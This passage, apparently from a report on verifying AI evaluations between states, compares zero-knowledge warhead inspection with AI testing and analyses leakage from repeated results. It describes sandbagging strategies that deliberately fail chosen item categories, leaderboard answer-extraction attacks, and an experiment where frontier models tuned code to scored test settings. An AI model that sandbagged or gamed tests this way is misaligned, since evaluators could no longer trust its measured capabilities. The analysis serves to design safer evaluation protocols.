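Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches, so the tenth probably matches too. Alice then empties the first bag into one bucket of the tenth pair and the second bag into the other, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If both buckets now hold 5,040, the bags held equal numbers, but Bob cannot tell whether each held 40 or 400.

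The warhead version uses bubbles instead of marbles. A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The bubbles remain, so their number accumulates over repeated exposures, and the tube has no electronics to tamper with. A warhead placed between a neutron source and a row of these tubes blocks some of the neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form an image of the warhead's interior, much like an X-ray.

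Glaser, Barak and Goldston published the protocol in *Nature* in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. The steps below, for one reference warhead and one test item, follow their 2013 version in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*.

1. The parties choose the reference warhead at random from a site where the host has deployed its weapons, since a deployed warhead is likely to be real. They seal both objects in containers.
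2. They agree on a number, *N*<sub>max</sub>, the count that a detector would reach with nothing in the beam. Suppose it is 1,000 bubbles.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions that she wants to measure.
4. The host, who knows the design, works out the expected count for each position, *N*<sub>exp</sub>. It secretly preloads a pair of detectors with the complement, so that *N*<sub>pre</sub> + *N*<sub>exp</sub> = *N*<sub>max</sub>. Where it expects 300 bubbles, it preloads 700.
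5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair goes with the reference warhead and which goes with the test item.
6. The parties expose both objects to the same dose of neutrons.
7. They count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector holds about 1,000, and the image is flat.

The inspector knew the number 1,000 beforehand, so she learns from a flat image only that the objects match. The random scatter around 1,000 must not reveal anything more. Bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance, a measure of scatter, equals the mean. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, the total would have a variance of only 300, and an inspector with enough repeated measurements could work out the secret number from the scatter. The host therefore uses neutrons for the preload too, so that it is also a Poisson count, with a mean of 700. The sum of two independent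 Poisson counts is another Poisson count, so the total has a mean and variance of 1,000 however it is divided between the preload and the measurement.

The inspector's choice in step 5 can catch a host who prepares a false preload to suit a fake. The host escapes if the inspector happens to pair the false preload with the fake, because both images then come out flat. With the other pairing, both images come out wrong. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, slightly less than the 97% that five independent coin tosses would give.

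Glaser and colleagues also simulated 367 detectors and a test object with tungsten rings. When they made a fake by replacing the tungsten with lead, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect it more than 99% of the time, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects for a second test.

### The 2016 demonstration

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method with real neutrons. The stand-in for the warhead was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood. The team used seven detectors, one viewing angle and one neutron energy to test an object identical to the reference and four fakes. They measured each object ten times and added up the counts, which gave an *N*<sub>max</sub> of 1,191 bubbles.

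The test statistic, *T*, is the sum of the squared differences between the seven counts and *N*<sub>max</sub>, each divided by the variance that a genuine object would produce.

| Object under the hood | *T* | Chance of a *T* at least this high for a genuine object |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453.35 | Below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | Below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
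| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | About 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The method easily detected the first three fakes. The last would fail if the parties rejected objects below a 5% chance but pass if the limit were 1%. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated tests for a difference this small. The experiment used no nuclear material and only one angle, so it supports the principle more than it shows what an inspection could detect.

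They also calculated how well a host could cheat with several objects. Let *n* be the number of objects, including the reference, and *β* the highest chance that a mismatched object and preload pass the test. The host's best plan is to present *n* − 1 fakes with preloads to suit them. The plan works if the inspector happens to give the one genuine preload to the reference, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The host therefore escapes with a probability of at most

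1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*).

With ten objects and a *β* of 0.1, this is 19%, and further tests would reduce it.

The inspector in this protocol sees every count, so the format can carry far more than one bit. For a genuine object, however, she could have produced equally informative numbers herself by drawing seven random counts around 1,191. The preload provides this secrecy, but only if it matches the object. A fake leaves a pattern in the counts, which Philippe and colleagues think might deter cheating.

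An honest host could suffer the same leak by accident. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the method for Sandia in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that a slightly misplaced object would show its edges in the counts, an incorrect neutron dose would expose part of the preload, and no dose would expose all of it. They also expect inspectors to ask for a demonstration that the equipment rejects fakes, but a rejection reveals information.

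Their proposed remedy is to discard the positions, in effect mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. A single wrong count would still fail the object, but nobody would know which part of the image it came from. An AI evaluation could similarly shuffle its item numbers before releasing per-item scores. Since each of those scores is only a pass or a fail, the shuffled list would reveal only the aggregate score. Bubble counts contain more detail, and Marleau and colleagues say that even the variance of the counts might reveal something sensitive.

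### Nuclear resonance fluorescence

Fast neutrons show an object's shape well but are poor at distinguishing isotopes, the forms of an element that differ in mass. A host might therefore pass an inspection with a carefully chosen substitute for weapons material. Vavrek and colleagues tested a method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that is much more sensitive to differences between isotopes.

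In nuclear resonance fluorescence, a nucleus absorbs a photon at one of the energies specific to its isotope and then emits one. The team sent a beam of photons through a test object and onto a metal foil containing the same isotopes, and detectors recorded what the foil emitted. Uranium in the object absorbs photons at uranium's energies, so the foil emits fewer of them. The height of each peak in the resulting spectrum depends on both the object and the foil, and the host keeps the foil's exact composition secret. The inspector can compare two objects measured with the same foil but should not be able to work out what either contains.

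The stand-in warheads were plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that represented explosives. In the hoaxes, lead replaced all or half of the uranium. The team compared six uranium peaks with those of the reference object and expressed the difference in standard deviations. Three all-lead hoaxes differed by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations, and the half-lead hoax by 4.6. A genuine object differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam varied from day to day.

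An alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations would have classified all five correctly. Vavrek and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5 for parties who mainly want to avoid accusing an honest host, but the half-lead hoax would have passed at that threshold. The same measurement can therefore pass or fail depending on which error the negotiators fear more.

The measurements took about an hour per object. Real warheads are several times thicker and their isotopes give weaker signals, so the same apparatus would take much longer. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle, and the hardest plutonium design they considered in about five hours.

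The inspector sees the spectra, so the method is not zero-knowledge. An inspector might combine several peaks into enough equations to solve for the unknown quantities. To prevent this, the host could add plates of secret thickness to the beam, so the inspector could at best calculate an upper limit for the warhead. The team left these plates out to get a stronger signal, so the experiment is better evidence that the method detects hoaxes than that it protects secrets. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a related test with neutrons, an encrypting filter and a single-pixel detector, which measures the total flow through an object instead of forming an image.

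### What a pass depends on

An inspector can check a full spectrum for signs of tampering, but a green light contains no data to check, so the inspector can trust the result only as far as they trust the equipment and, in a template check, the reference object. Marleau and colleagues observe that even if all the objects a host presents match one another, they could all also match an empty container.

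The zero-knowledge protocol doesn't remove this difficulty. It requires the reference warhead at every inspection, so the parties have to guard it continuously between visits. Choosing it from a deployed missile helps only if the inspector believes the missile carried a real warhead. After the 2016 demonstration, Princeton University (2016) still listed among the unresolved questions how to obtain and confirm that warhead, and how to maintain the preloaded detectors so that the inspector trusts them and the host's secrets stay safe.

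The protocol makes the equipment easier to trust. In conventional designs, the host controls the measurement to protect its secrets, so the inspector has little reason to believe the result. Marleau and colleagues value the inspector's last-minute choice because it lets her take part in the measurement without access to the secret data. After a flat result, the host can also hand over the detectors for testing, since they should no longer contain anything secret.

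### Where the comparison with AI tests fails

In a warhead inspection, only the host has a secret to protect. The host knows the warhead and the measurement, so it can predict the result and preload the detectors with the complement. In an AI evaluation, the tested state doesn't know the test items, so it can't calculate which scores to cancel. A warhead's owner may rehearse the measurement beforehand, but the testing state couldn't let the tested state rehearse without exposing the items.

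Arms inspections and AI evaluations also create opposite incentives. A host wants to prove that its object is a warhead, and it needs real plutonium to pass a plutonium test. A state whose AI model is being tested wants a verdict of "under the line", which a dangerous model can get by sandbagging. Inspectors would have similar trouble confirming that a container held no uranium. Yan and Glaser note that other materials easily block the low-energy gamma rays from uranium-235.

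Template checks work because warheads of one type are nearly identical. Developers train a new AI model to differ from the last one, and a mismatch would not show whether the new model was more dangerous. A template check could still confirm that the model in use is the one the testing state evaluated. This is easier for software than for warheads, because a digital fingerprint of the weights gives an exact answer without measurement noise. But even slight further training would change the fingerprint, whether or not it changed what the model could do.

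Capability is also a matter of degree. An object is either a warhead or something else, and negotiators can try to set the alarm threshold between the two. In the fluorescence experiment, the genuine object was 1.7 standard deviations from the reference and the nearest hoax was 4.6. Successive AI models may leave no such gap around the red line. A model that passes 39 items is hardly different from one that passes 41, and chance could put either on the other side of the line. Warhead inspectors who doubt a close result can measure the same object again, but a state testing an AI model has to write new items or reuse old ones that the tested state has already learned something from.

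## How leakage adds up over repeated evaluations

Reusing test items saves the testing state the work of writing new ones, but every further result adds to what the recipients already know. Capacity puts a simple limit on the total. If one result can take *n* values, a series of *T* results can take at most *n*<sup>*T*</sup>, and

log<sub>2</sub>(*n*<sup>*T*</sup>) = *T* × log<sub>2</sub> *n*,

so the capacities of the separate results add up. In the running example, a year of twelve evaluations can release at most 12 bits as threshold verdicts, about 92 bits as aggregate scores and 2,400 bits as per-item scores.

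This limit comes from counting the possible series, so it holds no matter what either state changes between evaluations. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) credits Espinoza and Smith with similar limits for min-entropy leakage.

The results of repeated evaluations can all concern one secret, or each can concern a different one. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* treats these cases separately. Its example is Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it between users. When users move about and a route breaks, the sender has to try again, and each attempt gives an observer another clue to the sender's identity. Similarly, if a testing state keeps the same 200 items while its rival submits a new model every month, the rival can combine a year's twelve results to learn about those items. The testing state gets only one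 result about each model.

### Why recipients usually learn less

A second result adds only what the recipient couldn't have predicted from the first. For a secret *X* and results *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub>, the mutual information is

*I*(*X*;*Y*<sub>1</sub>,*Y*<sub>2</sub>) = *I*(*X*;*Y*<sub>1</sub>) + *I*(*X*;*Y*<sub>2</sub>|*Y*<sub>1</sub>).

If a model always gives the same answers, testing it twice on the same items reveals nothing new. Successive models also tend to resemble each other, which limits what later tests can add. Suppose each new model passes at least as many items as the one before. The verdict can then change at most once, from "under the line" to "over the line", so only 13 series of twelve verdicts are possible, and they can carry at most 3.7 bits. Under the same assumption, twelve aggregate scores can carry about 63 bits, compared with 92 if scores could also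 fall.

A tested state can get closer to the limit by choosing what to submit. It learns most from a verdict when both outcomes seem equally likely, so it could design each submission with that in mind. For example, it could submit versions of one model that attempt only a set share of the items, picked at random, and deliberately fail the rest. If the threshold is 40 passes and the verdict changes when the share reaches about 70%, the full model would pass about 40/0.7, or 57 items. Five verdicts are enough to estimate the full model's score, typically to within about five passes. The tested state would then have most of the information in an aggregate score, which the format was meant to withhold.

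Negotiators should add up capacities rather than their own estimates of leakage, because several results can leak more together than the sum of what they leak separately. Suppose a testing state thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and each test gives the wrong verdict one time in five. After one "over the line" verdict, the chance of danger is 31%, so the state's best guess is still that the model is harmless. Neither verdict from a single test would change that guess, so the test's min-entropy leakage is zero. After two "over the line" verdicts from independent tests, the chance is 64% and the best guess changes, so the two tests together leak a little. When all the possible secrets are equally likely, the joint leakage is at most the sum of the separate ones.

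### Secret answers to known questions

How useful the bits are to a tested state depends on whether it can see the questions. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, distinguish a "challenge" set-up, in which developers have the test data but not the answers, from a "private" one, in which they have neither. Many machine-learning competitions use the challenge set-up, where a participant submits a list of answers, receives a score, and tries again.

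Suppose the test has 200 yes-or-no questions and the score is the number of correct answers. Identifying the answer key then takes 200 bits. Each score carries at most 7.65 bits, so 26 scores carry at most 199 bits, and the participant needs at least 27 scores.

The true minimum is probably higher, because most lists of answers score near the middle of the range, which makes their scores easy to predict. If every key is equally likely, one score carries about 4.87 bits on average, and a participant who fixes all the lists in advance needs at least 42. Mathematicians call this the coin-weighing problem, in which the goal is to find the counterfeits among *n* coins in as few weighings as possible, using a scale that shows how many counterfeits are in each group. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) gives the classical result that the minimum approaches 2*n*/log<sub>2</sub>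 *n* as *n* grows. For 200 coins this is about 52, but the formula is exact only in the limit.

Four coins show how weighing groups saves effort. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if coin *i* is counterfeit and 0 otherwise, and weigh three groups:

- coins 1, 2 and 4
- coins 1, 3 and 4
- coins 2, 3 and 4.

Three weighings are enough to identify all four coins. The three counts add up to 2(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>) + 3*x*<sub>4</sub>, which is odd only if coin 4 is counterfeit. If the counts are 2, 3 and 2, the sum is 7, so coin 4 is counterfeit. Subtracting it from each count leaves *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> = 2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> = 1, so coins 1 and 3 are counterfeit and coin 2 is genuine.

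*The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026) describes a method by the mathematician Lindström that extends the saving to any number of coins. By its formula, 63 weighings are enough for 192 coins and 67 for 200.

A test score counts correct answers across the whole list, while a weighing counts the "yes" answers within a chosen group. *Signature Codes for a Noisy Adder Multiple Access Channel* (2022) notes that the two problems are equivalent up to at most one extra query. The participant first answers "yes" to everything, which reveals how many correct answers are "yes". It can then convert the score of any list into the number of correct answers that are "yes" within a chosen group. In total, 68 scores reveal all 200 answers.

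Verdicts slow the participant down considerably. Each carries at most one bit, so the participant needs at least 200 of them. If it may leave questions blank, 208 are normally enough. It starts with a list of guesses, checks that the list scores at least 40, and uses up to eight more verdicts to find how much of the list to submit to score exactly 39. It then adds one further answer at a time, and the verdict changes only if that answer is correct. Once it knows 39 correct answers, it can use them to check the earlier guesses in the same way.

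| Format | Fewest results by counting | Enough with a known method | Time for the known method at twelve a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-item scores | 1 | 1 | One evaluation |
| Aggregate score | 27 | 68 | Just under six years |
| Threshold verdict | 200 | 208 | Over 17 years |

These times depend as much on how often scores are released as on the result format. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) mentions a medical competition that allowed each contestant five scored submissions a day. At that rate, 68 scores would take two weeks. More precise scores would also shorten these times, since even one can reveal a short answer key, as *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) showed for AUC, another common measure.

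### Secret questions

In the running example, the tested state can't choose a response to item 17 because it doesn't know what item 17 contains. The coin-weighing method therefore doesn't apply directly.

The tested state can still find out which skills the test covers. Suppose its full model passes 57 items, and a version trained to fail anything about network security passes 45. Twelve of the 57 passes then depended on network security. The tested state could submit the full model once and eleven versions that each lack one skill, then use the year's aggregate scores to estimate how much of the test depends on each skill. The estimates would leave out items that the full model already failed, because removing a skill doesn't change those results. They would also be less accurate if the model's answers varied from run to run or the training damaged other skills.

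Verdicts hide most of this. A drop from 57 passes to 45 leaves the model over the red line, so the verdict doesn't change. To make the verdict more sensitive, the tested state would first have to weaken its model until it passed just over 40 items. Removing a skill that accounted for a few passes would then change the verdict. Finding the right level would take several evaluations, and after that the tested state could check only one skill or group of skills per evaluation.

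An outline of the test would help a state that wanted to sandbag. Without seeing any of the questions, the state could train its model to fail on the skills covered and leave its other skills intact. Cioppa and colleagues conclude that any exposure of a private test set, even a number returned after each submission, makes the set less reliable over time.

### What the testing state learns by changing items

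If the testing state writes new items for every evaluation, the tested state learns little that will help it with the next set. But new items also let the testing state explore the model's abilities. If each set of 200 items covered a different field, twelve verdicts would show in which of twelve fields the model passes at least 20% of the items. Aggregate scores would also show how good it is in each. The testing state could instead make the items harder after every "over the line" verdict and easier after every "under the line" one, until it found the limit of the model's ability.

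Small changes to a test can turn aggregate scores into per-item scores. Suppose a model passes 57 of 200 items. The testing state replaces one item with a question that no model can answer and tests the same model again. If the score falls to 56, the model had passed the removed item. The coin-weighing method also works, since the testing state knows its own items and can test any group of them by replacing the rest with impossible questions. The testing state could recover the results for 200 items from 67 aggregate scores. At twelve evaluations a year, though, this would take more than five years, and by then the tested state would probably have replaced the model.

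A single verdict may reveal enough if the testing state wants only one narrow secret. It could write 200 items that all depend on the same fact, such as a detail of a classified design, and the verdict would show whether the model knew that fact. Limiting the verdict to one bit doesn't prevent this, because the testing state chooses what that bit reveals. If the tested state can't inspect the items, it has no obvious way to notice.

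Both governments therefore have something to lose whether test items are reused or changed. Over repeated evaluations, reusing items lets the tested state learn more about the test, while changing them lets the testing state learn more about the model.

### How feedback makes a score less reliable

Leakage to the tested state can also make later scores less trustworthy to the testing state. Adaptive reuse means testing new models on the same items after earlier results have influenced how those models were built. These models may pass or fail those items more often than other items of the same kind.

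The number of bits released limits the damage. A model's true pass rate is the share of items it would pass if tested on every item the testing state might have drawn, and its measured pass rate is the share it passes of the *N* items actually drawn. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a three-step argument for a limit.

1. Take a model that the tested state chose without any feedback about the items. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that its measured and true pass rates differ by *r* or more is at most 2e<sup>−2*Nr*²</sup>.
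2. Now let the tested state build its final model after receiving *k* bits of feedback. Those bits can form at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different histories. Whatever the tested state's strategy, each history leads it to one model, so at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> final models are possible.
3. The chance that any of these models has an error of *r* or more is at most the sum of their separate chances, or 2<sup>*k*</sup> × 2e<sup>−2*Nr*²</sup>.

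Setting this total equal to a small probability *β* and solving for *r* gives

*r* = √((*k* ln 2 + ln(2/*β*)) / (2*N*)).

The measured pass rate is within *r* of the true rate with probability at least 1 − *β*. The table uses 200 items and a *β* of 0.05.

| Feedback before the final model | *k* (bits) | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Twelve threshold verdicts | 12 | 17 |
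| Twelve aggregate scores | 92 | 41 |
| Twelve lists of per-item scores | 2,400 | No useful limit |

A model just under the red line passes 39 of 200 items, or 19.5%. Without earlier feedback, the testing state can be 95% confident that the model's true pass rate is below about 29%. That upper bound rises to 37% after twelve verdicts and to about 60% after twelve aggregate scores.

More items would help with the two coarser formats. To keep the error within 10 points, the testing state would need about 600 items after twelve verdicts. It would need about 5,300 after twelve aggregate scores, partly because a longer test has more possible scores. Extra items don't solve the problem with per-item scores, because each item also adds one bit of feedback. Even after a single list of per-item scores, the formula gives an error of at least 59 points, however long the test is.

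The formula is a worst-case guarantee that holds for any strategy, including deliberate cheating. An ordinary developer would usually cause much less distortion. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to work by Russo and Zou that bounds the average error using mutual information instead of capacity, so overlapping results do less harm on average. The guarantee holds only if the testing state draws its items at random from the wider group and the tested state has no other source of information about them. If a spy copied part of the test, those bits would also count as leakage.

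### A cheating strategy that needs one bit at a time

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves the same worst-case limit for AI systems that revise a program after each score. It also describes a strategy whose effect grows at the same rate as the limit, so the limit does not overstate how fast the effect can grow.

The strategy requires a model that can recognize an item's category and behave differently in each. Suppose there are 24 equally common categories. By chance, a sample of 200 items will contain more items from some categories than from others. The tested state groups the categories into 12 pairs and uses one bit of feedback per pair to learn which category has more items in the test. It then builds a final model that fails every item in the more frequent category of each pair and passes every item in the other.

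This model passes 50% of all the items that the testing state might have drawn, but on average only about 40% of the 200 items in the test. Twelve leaked bits have therefore lowered the measured score by about 10 points, more than half of the formula's 17-point maximum. Gallego describes the strategy for a developer who wants a high score, and a state that wants a low one reverses it.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the tested state's model recognises the categories inside the enclave, so the state never needs to read an item. The red line is more of an obstacle, because the strategy compares two versions of a model, whereas a threshold verdict compares one version with a fixed score. A verdict can replace the comparison only if the reference version scores almost exactly on the line.

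### Gallego's experiment

Gallego also tested what AI systems do with feedback when nobody asks them to cheat. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, wrote short programs for a graphics chip, with 10 tasks in scientific computing and 12 in cryptography. In each round, a model proposed a program, the test software measured its speed and correctness in a few settings, and the program replaced the previous best if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winner once in a held-out setting, one not used for scoring.

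In 53 cases, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original in the settings used for scoring. In 16 of these, or 30%, the improvement didn't carry over to the held-out setting. Gallego examined all 16:

- Nine programs were tuned to the particular settings in the test.
- Three used a method that suited the test data but not other data.
- Two gave wrong results in the held-out setting.
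- Two had real improvements that the hardware left no room to show.

In one of the first nine, GPT-5.5 wrote a special routine for a size that appeared in the test. Its program ran almost three times as fast as the original in the scored settings, but less than a quarter as fast in the held-out one.

Some programs that passed the final check had also exploited the test. The descriptions of three cryptography tasks mistakenly disclosed the held-out setting, and four winning programs contained code written specifically for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated those tasks, the code written in response to it disappeared. Models could still guess a held-out setting that followed a public standard. This suggests that secrecy protects a state's test less if a rival can predict what the test covers.

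The experiment doesn't show how quickly verdicts would cause the same problem, because its feedback was far more detailed. The models received detailed speeds for each setting, which Gallego counts as 1,920 bits over ten rounds with three settings. Telling them only whether each program beat the previous best would have given them 10 bits. With only three settings, the formula provides no guarantee even at 10 bits. The models could also see which settings counted towards the score, while a tested state in the running example would not see the items. Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of task and model once, so the 30% is a rough figure. The experiment provides better evidence that selection by score can produce this behaviour without any intention to cheat than it does of how often this happens.

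### Ten thousand scores on 100 tasks

The ARC Prize competition is closer to the running example, because its entrants see neither the questions nor the answers of the final test. Its tasks are visual puzzles in which a system must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Entrants submit programs that run without internet access on 100 private tasks. They then receive a score.

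The organisers used the same 100 hidden tasks in all four competitions between 2020 and 2024. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that participants had by then received about 10,000 scores on these tasks. They call this a "significant risk of overfitting", because each score could reveal a little about the tasks. ARC Prize's announcement of the winners (2024) gives the same figure but mentions only "some risk".

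At roughly 7 bits each, 10,000 scores can carry about 70,000 bits. After that much feedback, the formula gives no guarantee for a score on 100 tasks. Yet the best result on the private tasks at the end of 2024 was 55.5%, up from 20% in 2020, so the entrants had clearly not extracted most of the answers. Chollet and colleagues attribute the progress in 2024 to new methods. They don't estimate how much of it came from overfitting, and they had no direct way to measure that without a fresh set of equally difficult tasks.

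The entrants were less able to combine their results than a government would be. The scores were spread across many separate teams, 1,430 in 2024 alone, and most of them were trying to build a better puzzle solver rather than map the test. A tested state would receive far fewer scores, but it could plan every submission as part of one investigation and pool the results.

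## Rules that limit what repeated results reveal

Organisers of machine-learning competitions already face participants who plan their submissions to extract the answers. Competition rules limit when a score appears, how precise it is and how long a test stays in use. Some of these rules would also suit an agreement between states, but others depend on conditions that rivals wouldn't meet.

### An attack with random answers

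*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject being tested. The test has *n* yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and the attacker receives a score for each list of answers it submits.

1. The attacker submits *k* lists of random answers.
2. It keeps the lists that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, it takes the majority answer among the lists it kept, and it submits the result as its final list.

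With 4,000 questions, a random list gets 2,000 right, give or take about 32. The lists that the attacker keeps average about 2,025, or 50.6%. The majority vote combines their small leads over 50%, while most of the errors cancel out. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists would raise the final score to about 61%. Blum and Hardt prove that the lead over 50% grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of random lists and *n* is the number of questions.

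They simulated the attack with 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000, because the attacker had learned nothing about them. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, made the attack more efficient by reversing every list that scored below half instead of discarding it. On a test with 1,000 answers, his score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

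### The Ladder

The attack works because an ordinary leaderboard shows even small improvements that are due to chance. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new error rate only when it is lower than the best so far by a set margin, *η*.

1. The organiser sets the best error rate so far, *R*<sub>0</sub>, to infinity.
2. For submission *t*, the organiser measures the error rate *e*<sub>t</sub> on the hidden answers.
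3. If *e*<sub>t</sub> < *R*<sub>t−1</sub> − *η*, then *R*<sub>t</sub> is *e*<sub>t</sub> rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise *R*<sub>t</sub> = *R*<sub>t−1</sub>.
4. The participant sees only *R*<sub>t</sub>.

Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the best error rate so far is 0.30. Submissions with error rates of 0.295 and 0.60 both get the reply 0.30. A submission with an error rate of 0.284 gets the reply 0.28.

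The guarantee comes from counting possible histories, as in the feedback formula for repeated evaluations. The best error rate can fall only about 1/*η* times, so a full history only has to record when it fell and to what value. After *t* submissions, this takes at most (1/*η* + 2) × log<sub>2</sub>(4*t*/*η*) bits. A larger margin *η* leaks fewer bits but makes the reported score coarser. With the best choice of margin, the reported value is very likely to stay within a constant multiple of (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup> of the true error rate of the best submission so far. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so a participant gains little by submitting thousands more.

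In the 4,000-answer simulation, the attacker adapted to the Ladder by keeping only lists that set a record. Records become rarer as the best score improves, and only about seven of 1,000 random lists would set one even if any improvement counted, however small. The final score was no more misleading than the score of the luckiest random list.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions through the Ladder, taken from a competition on Kaggle, a platform that hosts such contests. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten. The Ladder therefore did little harm to an honest competition, though this one had shown little overfitting to begin with.

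These tests used a version that sets its own margin from the statistical uncertainty in the difference between two submissions. Zheng got around it by changing two answers at a time and keeping whatever improved the score. This works because the uncertainty between two nearly identical submissions is so small that correcting two answers sets a record. A fixed margin blocks this method but requires a large test. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Zheng estimates that a precision of 10 points needs about 1,000 items and a precision of 1 point needs a million. By the same rule, 200 items support a precision of about 17 points.

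In the running example, an enclave could use the Ladder to report the highest number of passes so far, in steps of 20. Twelve such reports have only 646,646 possible sequences, so they can reveal at most 19.3 bits, compared with 92 bits for twelve aggregate scores. The worst-case error from the feedback formula falls from 41 points to 21, though rounding can add up to 5 more.

But a record of the highest score would be a poor basis for an agreement. After one model passed 57 items, the enclave would keep reporting 60 for every safer model that followed, so the tested state could never clear any of them. Blum and Hardt can give such a strong guarantee because they estimate only the best submission so far, whereas an agreement needs a result for each model.

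### One bit is enough to guide a search

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reduced the Ladder's reply to a single bit indicating whether a submission beat the previous best. AI agents based on Claude Opus used this feedback to develop models for eight tasks, from classifying images to predicting text. On fresh data, their models matched or slightly outperformed those of agents that saw full numerical scores.

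This helps honest developers, who would lose little if they received only one bit. But a dishonest developer could also make good use of one bit, so a government should not assume that a one-bit reply is too crude to steer a rival's research. The reply in this experiment was more useful than a verdict against a fixed threshold, because it compared each submission with the latest record.

Bertran and colleagues also capped the number of submissions at 50 and the number of improvements at seven. With 5,000 test items, these caps guarantee that the seventh record is within 4.7 points of the truth. With 200 items, the margin would be about 23 points.

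### Several ways to be the best

The Ladder gives weaker protection when a test has several scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with *d* criteria, such as topics, where users may give each criterion any weight. After each submission, the organiser reports only the best weighted score so far.

In an example from their paper, three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two topics. The first model sets the initial record. The second is better if the topics count equally, with an average of 40% against 50%. The third is best if only the second topic counts. All three therefore set a record under some weighting, and each record gives the developers new feedback. On a leaderboard with equal weights, the third model would have left the record unchanged.

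Allouah and Duchi prove how many test items the organiser needs in the worst case to keep the best scores accurate over *k* submissions. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of items grows in proportion to log *k*. Once there are about log *k* criteria, it grows in proportion to √*k*, which is no better than reporting an accurate score for every submission. For a million submissions, log<sub>2</sub> *k* is about 20 and √*k* is 1,000, though the actual numbers of items also depend on constants. The √*k* rate applies even if the organiser names the best model and withholds its score.

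They then attacked four collections of language-model tests, using archived results. The attacker built thousands of routers, programs that use a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models. It kept the rules that appeared to do well and combined them by majority vote into a final router. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only if that score set a new record. With multi-criteria feedback, it saw a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one.

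The table shows how often the final router was a false winner, meaning it ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones. Each benchmark had 250 trials.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, multi-criteria feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
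| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the fresh items. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw scores for about 1,000 of its random routers under multi-criteria feedback but only about two under scalar feedback. LiveBench, the closest match to the running example, gave poor protection with its 204 items under either kind of feedback. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, far more than an agreement would allow.

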